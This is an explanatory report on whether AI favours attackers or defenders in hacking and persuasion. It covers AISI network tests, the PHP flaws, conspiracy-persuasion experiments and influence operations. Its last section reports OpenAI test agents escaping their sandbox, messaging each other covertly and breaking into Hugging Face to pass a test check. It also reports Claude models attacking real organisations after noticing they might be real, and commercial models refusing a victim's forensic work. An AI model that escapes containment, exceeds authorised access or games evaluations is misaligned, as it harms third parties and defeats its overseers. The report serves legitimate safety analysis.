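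The study can't show which side gains more from a shared capability, because attackers didn't have Mythos Preview. It measures the value of a head start, and its results give some support to differential access. Mosk expects the race to depend on both sides' capabilities once attackers have similar models.

### Repairing a system while people use it

Defenders may not be able to use the same model as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the reasons given by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture.

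An attacker's agent can easily tell whether an exploit worked, and it can try again if the exploit failed. Automated tools handle this kind of clear feedback well. A defender's agent often lacks such feedback. If nothing happens after it changes a firewall rule, it may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers, because defenders work on systems that people are using. A bad patch can cut off everyone who works from home. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. He writes that a botched repair may look much like an attack to a company's board, except that the board can reprimand the defender.

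This argument is consistent with Mosk's results because the two concern different defenders. Microsoft can test a patch on its own machines for weeks before releasing it, and when it looks for flaws, a crash is almost as clear a signal as an attacker gets. Chismon mostly describes the hospital that has to install the patch and may have no spare copy of its network to test it on. The software maker can therefore use AI nearly as freely as the attacker does, but the hospital can't.

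A contest between AI agents produced some evidence for Chismon's view a year earlier. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practicing hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.

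The defending agents' apparent advantage depended on how defensive success was measured. Of the 46 teams, 25 (54.3 percent) patched at least one flaw, while 13 (28.3 percent) broke into the other team's computer. But only 11 teams (23.9 percent) patched a flaw and kept their services running throughout, and only 7 (15.2 percent) also kept the attacker out. Neither of these last two rates differed significantly from the attackers' success rate.

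The defenders' advantage disappeared once they had to keep the computer working. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction, so the result doesn't show that attackers had the advantage. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because patching one flaw is easier than breaking in, and the defending agents started with full control of their computer while the attacking agents had only an address.

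Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and newer ones may break fewer services. A real defender would usually have more than 15 minutes. But the contest shows why a test of defensive AI should count interruptions as well as patches. A blue agent that fixes a hospital's flaws by shutting down its appointment system causes some of the same harm an attacker could.

Chismon suggests that defenders start by giving AI agents low-risk jobs, such as summarizing threat reports, and judge each further step by how many systems it affects, how important those systems are, how predictable the result is and whether someone can undo it. He advises organizations to keep improving their security by ordinary means until autonomous repair is safe, a condition the NCSC's own Cyber Shield also depends on.

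### The December 2026 test

Attacking agents have improved greatly since that contest. On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated network called Zero Energy, which is much harder than the one Mythos Preview beat in the spring.

According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers considered likely threats, reviewed the network's security, and didn't plant any way in. Many hacking exercises contain a deliberately planted solution, but here the model had to find out whether a way in existed.

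GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's blog post on the test gives a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

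The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended.

Criminals would find these models harder to use with the safeguards on, but the safeguards don't stop every harmful request. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get around its restrictions on cyber attacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

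The absence of defenders may matter even more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that in an earlier evaluation, the model succeeded on every small task in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. It succeeded only 52 percent of the time on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can move through a network may still set off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to them.

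Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the same model broke into the institute's hardened network. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two evaluations used different targets and the setup error may have helped the model in the later one. They show that a network can pass a careful security review and still not withstand these models.

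The institute said its findings supported a "Critical" rating for both Astra models under OpenAI's classification of cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

None of this shows which side gains more, because only the attacker had the model. The owner of a real network could spend the same $168 to find the way in first and close it. A more informative test would let the owner do that, give the model to a security team as well, and count any interruptions the team caused.

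### Attacks in the autumn

For several months, defenders seemed to be ahead. On September 22, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

By late November, that had changed. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

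The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which advises organizations on such attacks, makes the same point in its title. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also makes this point, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed to AI that can find and exploit old weaknesses. It warns that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

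Other countries reported attacks too. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That was roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Investigators think many of these breaches involved AI, but the figures don't show how many. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

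In its December post on offensive AI, the NCSC wrote that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". After the Zero Energy results, it told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The autumn attacks mostly used weaknesses that organizations already knew how to fix, but the test suggests that fixing those may not be enough for much longer.

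### Two flaws in PHP

The case of PHP shows that defenders may have little time even when they find a flaw first. An estimated 70 percent of websites use this programming language. Security researchers checked it with the help of OpenAI and Google models, found two critical flaws and reported them to its maintainers, who released emergency fixes on October 21 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*).

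News of the flaws spread before the fixes were released. People feared that attackers with AI would work out the details and build exploits before website owners could protect themselves. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. They faced the problem Chismon describes, because the safest response also kept out some of their own readers.

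By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The leak of a serious flaw in very common software didn't lead to immediate disaster, although attackers had a working exploit. Five days is too short to show that defenders won.

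Researchers had used other companies' AI models to do what Project Glasswing was supposed to encourage, but the websites still had to wait for a fix and install it. The NCSC has warned of the same problem on a larger scale, a "patch wave" in which new flaws come to light faster than most organizations can repair them.

### Why both results can be true

Mosk found no rise in attacks on newly disclosed Glasswing flaws, while the NCSC and others found a marked rise in attacks using AI. The findings cover different periods and count different things.

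| | Mosk's study | Reports from autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Flaws disclosed by August at the latest, followed until late October | Mostly September to early December |
| What they count | Newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited | Attacks and breaches, whatever the way in |
| Targets | Software from 13 large organizations | Organizations of many kinds |
| Defenders | Software makers with early access to Mythos Preview | Whoever runs the system under attack |
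| Attackers' AI | Weaker than Mythos Preview | Automated tools with open models or resold access |

Break-ins can increase without a rise in Mosk's data, which count only software flaws that attackers begin to exploit soon after disclosure. If a thief's agent gets into a school with a password that a teacher also used elsewhere, the break-in adds to the autumn figures but not to Mosk's data, because it involves no software flaw. A break-in through a 2023 flaw that the school never patched wouldn't raise Mosk's count either. A thousand break-ins through the same new flaw would count as one exploited flaw.

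The difference between software makers and their customers matters even when an attack uses a new flaw. In the example with 100 flaws, if attackers find 90 and the software maker fixes nine tenths, 9 stay usable on a computer with every update. If a clinic installs only half of the updates, its d is 0.45 and about 50 flaws stay usable. The same program can therefore be on the side of the curve that favors defenders at Microsoft but on the attackers' side at the clinic.

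Glasswing's disclosures might have contributed to the rise, but there is little sign of this so far. Mosk found only five post-launch Glasswing flaws that attackers first exploited in the 90 days after disclosure, and the NCSC's descriptions suggest that most of the autumn attackers used older weaknesses. Mosk can extend the study as more data come in, which should show whether attackers were just slow to use the new flaws.

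Lohn doubts that it is useful to ask whether the overall balance favors offense or defense, and the evidence from 2026 supports his doubt. Early access helped large software makers find and fix many more flaws, though nobody has yet shown that it reduced the number of attacks. Many of the organizations that use their software have gained much less, because they can't install fixes as fast as the makers release them and can't safely leave installation to an agent. A quicker and safer way to install updates would probably help those organizations more than another model that finds flaws.

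## Evidence on who gains more in persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of a software patch, because correcting a false belief means reaching each believer separately, and a later message may bring the belief back. If defenders have an advantage, it probably comes from being right, since true claims should have more evidence behind them.

### One model arguing both sides

Costello and colleagues tested whether truth helps persuasion by having a model argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. They exchanged up to ten messages with the model, then rated the theory again. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

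The first three studies used GPT-4o. One used a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training, and another used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. The third study also used the standard version but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the model's checkable claims that the fact-check rated false.

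| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, with truth constraint | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the truth constraint, the model was about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, the same share as the version without safeguards.

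Debunking more often led people to largely give up the theory, while promotion more often made them slightly more suspicious. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16 percent of participants by at least 40 points, and promotion moved 7 percent that far.

Participants didn't seem to notice when the model was misleading them. In the study without safeguards, they rated the strength of the promoting model's arguments 4.1 out of 5 and the debunking model's 3.8, and their trust in AI rose more after promotion than after debunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that the promoting model seemed more agreeable because participants had picked theories they already found partly believable.

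### Misleading with true facts

The truth constraint made promoting a theory more than 60 percent less effective but left debunking about as effective as before. This is because the standard model made few false claims when it argued against a theory, even when it was allowed to lie, presumably because it had enough real evidence.

The constraint weakened promotion in two ways. In about 15 percent of the conversations, the model didn't promote the theory as instructed. It often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average across these conversations. In the others, the model did argue for the theory but raised belief by only 7 to 8 points, 64 percent of the standard version's effect. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points that promotion lost, and noncompliance accounts for the other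 3.

When the researchers left out theories that the model wouldn't promote, debunking was only about 3 points stronger than promotion, and the true difference could be close to zero. They hadn't preregistered this study separately and describe its results as exploratory.

A model that says only true things can still raise belief in a false theory by choosing which facts to mention. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Suppose someone suspects that the local water company is hiding contamination. A chatbot could truthfully say that the company replaced its head of testing in March, that it once published a safety report late, and that a neighboring town had contaminated water. It could leave out that every recent test came back clean, and a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would find no errors.

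The conversations suggest this happened. Among the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the study without safeguards and by 11.5 points in the study of the standard version.

Models can slant true facts even when nobody asks them to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. For each decision, the model received three facts in favor and three against, and wrote two summaries. It wrote one under neutral instructions and the other after being told that an institution wanted the summary to serve a goal, such as persuading more people to sign up.

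The models rarely left out a fact in either summary. But when they wrote for the institution, they described the facts in more flattering terms and put favorable facts before unfavorable ones 4 to 17 percentage points more often than in the neutral version. The researchers didn't test whether readers reached different decisions. Still, a truth constraint that checks each claim separately would miss this kind of slant, and so would a check for missing facts.

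### Who sets the instructions

In the GPT-4o study, the researchers put the truth constraint in the model's instructions. A health agency could do the same with a vaccine chatbot, which would probably then make fewer mistakes. A propagandist would leave the constraint out. The constraint protects people from a dishonest operator only if the developer builds it into the model so that the operator can't switch it off.

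Costello and colleagues' fourth study tested whether developers had done this. It used four newer models with their developers' normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
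| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations and declined to take part in another 16 percent, so people believed the theory less afterward. The other three models promoted theories about as well as they debunked them. When told to debunk, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

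GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can make a capable model that resists this use. But GPT-4o, from the same company, almost always complied, so the protection can change from one model to the next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since, and these results don't show how those models would respond. A propagandist could also use one of the other models, or an open-weight model, instead of GPT-5.2.

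Of the three models that promoted theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. A comparison of three models is weak evidence, but the result fits a much larger study's findings about lying.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. They also used a model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers.

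The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. Models told to rely on facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the conversation to the participant's views or background added less than half a point on average, although many people fear this kind of targeting most.

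More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The fact-check rated 81 percent of all claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to rely on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of features they tested would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, they estimated, compared with 16 percent on average.

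The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. A model that produces many claims quickly may just make more mistakes. If so, a defender with plenty of accurate evidence loses little persuasiveness by refusing to lie, which would also explain why the truth constraint didn't weaken debunking. But a defender who tries to make a model as persuasive as possible will probably spread more errors, which would embarrass a health agency but might not bother a propagandist.

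Holding back the most powerful models may protect people less from persuasion than from hacking. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.6 points more persuasive. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In cyber security, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than its predecessor. Early access to a much better model helps defenders less if propagandists can get similar results from a small one. The persuasion study ended in May 2025, and the gap between small and large models may have changed since.

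AI models have a clear advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved people by 4.6 points more. A model limited to human message length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

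These results support part of RAND researcher William Marcellino's argument that AI-run campaigns call for a response at the same scale. A fact-checker who types each reply will probably persuade fewer people than a model would, even if both have the same number of conversations. But a propagandist can use the same kind of model, and the experiment didn't test two models competing for the same person's opinion.

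### Corrections and warnings

The final stage of Costello and colleagues' studies came closest to such a contest. After each conversation in which the AI promoted a belief, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a new copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the study without safeguards, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

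In the study of newer models, participants who had heard the case against a theory also went through a correction, and it didn't undo the debunking. Since the correction did reverse the effect of promotion, checking the model's claims gives defenders an advantage.

The advantage depends on people getting the correction. In the experiments, the correction came immediately, from a model with access to the whole earlier conversation, and participants had just learned that they might have been deceived. Someone who talks with a propagandist's chatbot at home may never see a rebuttal, or may see one weeks later from a source they don't trust.

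People are poor at noticing on their own that a chatbot keeps misleading them. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right assistant 67 percent of the time and an always-wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that was not reliable. A person who has just accepted a conspiracy theory usually gets no such feedback.

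Jones and colleagues also found that true claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their answers. The conspiracy studies deliberately recruited undecided people, so a doctor might be much harder to mislead about vaccines than those results suggest. Committed believers may also be harder to correct. In Costello and colleagues' experiments after the attacks on Trump and Kirk, debunking lowered belief by about 7 points among people who held a theory, although those experiments also differed in other ways.

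In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people in advance that a chatbot was meant to persuade them cut the average change in opinion from about 13 points to 6.3. A similar notice that left out the intent to persuade made no measurable difference. But a law requiring notices that disclose this intent could favor propagandists, because a health agency would comply and lose about half its persuasive effect, while a covert campaign would ignore the law.

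### What people would post

A belief does more damage if people spread it, so Costello and colleagues asked participants in the study of newer models to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Participants also rated how likely they were to share it.

Debunking changed these posts much more than promotion did. After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22 points. After promotion by Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, the share who would publish a post in favor rose by about 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase for Gemini 3 Pro was smaller. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking moved posts about three times as much as promotion did.

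Changes in belief don't fully explain the difference, because promotion and debunking moved beliefs by similar amounts. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. If so, a false theory might persuade many readers without many of them going on to spread it.

Nobody published these posts because the researchers didn't want to spread conspiracy theories. According to earlier research, what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share, but people might be less careful in an anonymous forum or among friends who already believe the theory. Other experiments have measured real actions. The charity test involved real donations, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to support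 petitions, but neither compared true claims with false ones.

### Counter-messages on real platforms

In all these experiments, people had agreed to take part and were usually paid. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) call this a critical bottleneck, because it's unclear how many people would choose to have a long political argument with a chatbot. On social media, a defender often gets a single reply that the reader can scroll past.

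*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) describes a field experiment that shows how much less a single reply can do. The experiment included 2,664 users of the social media platform X who had posted hateful messages. Some received a standard reply that appealed to their empathy or warned them about the consequences of such posts. Others received a reply of the same kind that the open-weight model Llama 3 had written for their post, and a control group received no reply. The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

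Only the standard warning clearly helped. Users who received it wrote an average of about one fewer hateful post than the control group's nine. Users who received a tailored warning wrote 0.8 more hateful posts than those who received the standard one. Tailored appeals to empathy made people about 3 percentage points less likely to delete the original post. The researchers made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. They suspect users recognized the replies as machine-written and resented them.

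Llama 3 is now an old model, and *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reaches the more favorable conclusion stated in its title. Hateful posts are also a different problem from false beliefs, because a user may know that a message is cruel and still want to send it.

The experiment also shows how much counter-messaging can look like an influence operation. The researchers ran accounts under invented names and filled them with harmless posts, such as ones about sunsets, so the accounts would pass for ordinary users. A university ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers told users about it afterward, but an outsider who saw only the accounts would have had trouble telling what they were for.

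Open counter-messaging has done better. On X's Community Notes, users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. X now also accepts labeled notes from AI systems. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a system that wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

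Raters in the political center scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger political leanings, especially on the right. Raters also found the AI notes less opinionated and better sourced. But only 13 percent of the AI notes became public, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. X let AI systems write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes often arrived later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker looked only at people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

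Community Notes favors defenders in a way that a private conversation doesn't, because a propagandist's misleading note would have to convince people on both sides before the public saw it. A note of carefully chosen true facts might still get through. The study measured what raters thought of the notes, so it can't show whether reading one changed anyone's mind about the post.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted almost 1.7 million English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok or a similar bot from the AI company Perplexity between February and September 2025. These users wanted an answer and weren't paid to ask, which makes the bottleneck look less severe.

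But Grok's answers agreed with professional fact-checkers only 54.5 percent of the time, according to *Asking Grok* (2026), which cites Renault and colleagues. Grok also usually answered before any Community Note was available. Errors can do harm even when a model is much more accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an older model correctly identified 90 percent of false headlines, but seeing its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it called a true headline false, people believed the headline less.

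xAI, which makes Grok, also controls the instructions behind all those answers. In Costello and colleagues' study, Grok 4 readily made false claims when its instructions allowed it, so the value of such a service depends heavily on the company that runs it.

### Influence operations outside experiments

There is little evidence that AI influence operations change many minds. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread, or that it worked better than manipulation written by people. AI companies that investigated such operations had found few signs that people shared the material widely. Only about 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was identified as AI-generated, although some machine-written posts must go unrecognized.

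The report also gives reasons to expect smaller effects in real life than in experiments. Outside an experiment, people have more to lose from a wrong belief, and they hear from others who disagree. A voter may hear a claim, a rebuttal and a friend's opinion on the same day, while a participant who talks with one chatbot for ten minutes hears only its side.

The strongest case to the contrary came in October, when OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI had banned. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Russian operation ran a supposed research center in Latin America and tried mainly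 to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

The rating is weak evidence of how persuasive AI is, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to produce campaign material. Much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). AI may have made the operation cheaper to run, but people did much of the work that the public saw.

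The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. That number measures how many editors it fooled, but some readers may have ignored or disbelieved the articles.

The effect of a successful campaign can be hard to detect. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. Americans were already arguing about this, so a rise in opposition to data centers wouldn't show that the comments had worked. A platform could learn more by surveying users who had seen a campaign's posts and similar users who hadn't, but none of these reports on influence operations includes such a survey.

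## Whether the capability stays where its builders put it

Giving a hospital early access to a strong hacking model protects it only while attackers don't have a comparable one. The best models in cyber security are far enough ahead of the rest to be worth guarding, whereas in persuasion small models can nearly match large ones. Cyber ranges, user vetting and early access all depend on keeping the best models away from attackers.

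During a test, a model can break out of the environment meant to contain it. Someone can steal a tool or take control of it. Another developer can copy the capability, or build an equivalent, and publish the result.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the test in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to find the limits of the models' abilities before deciding what safeguards they would need, so it left off the filters it applies for customers. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet, but they could download software packages through an internal service that was connected.

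The agents got out through the package service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to May. While OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the attack, agents that should have worked alone began leaving one another messages in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team saw signs of this in late May. The people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know what those signs meant, so they fixed the flaws they knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. By July 8 the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online.

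On July 10 an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the following weekend the agents used these and previously unknown flaws to take control of servers in several parts of Hugging Face's network. They got some private data and more credentials, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster.

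OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, after Hugging Face had announced that an unknown AI system had attacked it. According to the programmer Simon Willison's chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face between the announcement and the alert to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

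METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the secret value that counts as the answer, because they had worked it out from code published online. But they had also read that ExploitGym checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to pass that check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

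### What went wrong in the test

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for probing the systems around a task. OpenAI had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't used it on these tests. When it later ran the software on the records, it found that its security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

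In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the models went rogue. They argue that this shifts responsibility away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models were following OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system.

They are right about who made those choices, and OpenAI's later tests support them. The models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they were put back in the software and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. But the claim that the models only followed instructions goes too far. One agent, in its reasoning, called the attack "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Other agents read the same message board, judged the activity unethical and left. If agents with the same task could recognize the limit, a vague instruction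 can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of July 7 to 13, Fortune (2026) reports. The missed warnings in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network fall outside those dates, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

The incident weakens the case for training offensive agents in confinement. Zhuo and colleagues would give their red agent no route to the internet, which is stricter than what OpenAI did. OpenAI's sandbox had one indirect route, left open so that agents could install ordinary software, and an agent skilled at breaking into computers got through it. Zhuo and colleagues also want a tamper-evident log of everything the agent does. OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, but nobody read the important ones in time.

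### Investigators blocked by safeguards

Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with the help of AI, and it also wanted to use AI to determine what the attacker had touched from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An earlier Fortune article (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reported that they refused much of the work.

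The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, so they didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log to an outside company. The model helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

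For a few days, safeguards stopped the victim but not the attacker, because OpenAI had reduced the attacker's safeguards for the test. Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. It is a single case, and a vetted-access program could have prevented it. OpenAI (2026) reports that it added Hugging Face to its own program afterward. But vetting helps only defenders who applied before they had a problem. A school that finds an intruder in its network on a Saturday, for example, can't wait for approval.

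Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company distributes open models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the investigators had a usable model that weekend only because a developer had given up control of it, and thieves could download it just as easily.

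### Other tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that ran it, had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told that it had no connection.

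The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs it recognized that the company was real and carried on, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, then concluded that everything was a simulation.
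- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model was the one that stopped, but it acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't establish a trend. Less encouragingly, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached had noticed the break-in.

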